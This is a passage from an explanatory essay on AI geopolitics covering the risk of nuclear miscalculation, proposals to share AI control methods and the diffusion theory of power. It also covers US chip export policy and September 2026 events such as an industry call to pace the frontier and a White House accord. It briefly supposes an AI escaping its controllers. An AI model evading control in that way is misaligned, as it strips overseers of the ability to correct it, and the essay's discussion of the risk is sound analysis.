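They doubted that a government would deliberately attack a nuclear power's data centres merely because of what its AI might one day do. They were more worried about miscalculation. Governments can't count a rival's AI capability the way they count its missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might not know that a cyberattack had already damaged its defences. Shorter warning times could tempt a weaker country to automate its nuclear launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Even a mistaken fear of a decisive advantage could therefore cause a war.

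Rendall and colleagues wrote that China didn't seem to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that much of the talk of a race came from American companies. They feared that the United States could provoke the race it expected. China's public conduct is useful evidence about its policy, though a government that wanted a decisive advantage would have good reason not to announce it.

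Among other measures, they proposed that countries share methods for keeping AI under control, even without an agreement, since no state gains from a rival's AI escaping. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a method that makes an AI reliably follow orders also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

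### Advantage through use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that a country's power depends less on inventing a technology than on using it widely. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he compared countries across three industrial revolutions. Germany led in the new chemical industry of the late 19th century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributed this to the spread of machine tools and standard parts through many American industries, and to the large number of ordinary engineers who could work with them. In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States because it was strong in electronics. Ding explained Japan's failure to do so by the wider use of computers in the American economy.

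If AI follows this pattern, a country could build the best model and still fall behind a rival that trained more people to use a slightly worse one. Ding and Allan Dafoe had made a similar case about armies in 2023. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe thought a country was unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. It would also need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

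Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote about the same obstacle in a 2026 book on the geopolitics of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite him and the political scientist James Fearon as saying that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Fearon also thought countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

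Ding's cases are good evidence about economic leadership over decades but weaker evidence about a sudden military advantage, because none of the earlier technologies could do its own engineering. An AI that could redesign factories and train their workers might spread much faster than electricity did. A state could also use some weapons without changing its economy. If a few hundred people had software that could disable an enemy's nuclear command, it wouldn't matter whether their own country's hospitals and banks had adopted AI.

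These views imply different policies. The United States gains by training workers and selling its technology abroad if power comes from wide use, but selling advanced chips to China is a serious mistake if power comes from a brief lead in the most capable systems. American policy has followed both views. The government restricted chip exports but later loosened the controls repeatedly, and allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues took this as a sign that the United States wasn't racing consistently.

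### September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry"; in January 2025 he had still placed it in the future. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic would bring in such evaluators whatever others did, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down.

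The companies can let evaluators in without falling behind in the race. Slowing down is harder, because a company that slows alone may lose ground. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", but his specific promise was about evaluators.

President Trump still described AI as a contest to be won, proclaiming, according to Rendall and colleagues, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Better controls could make an accident less likely, but the accord doesn't remove the reason to race.

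A few days earlier, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, one of the dangers critics of sabotage had raised, but neither government would learn from it how much of its rival's AI research was already automated.
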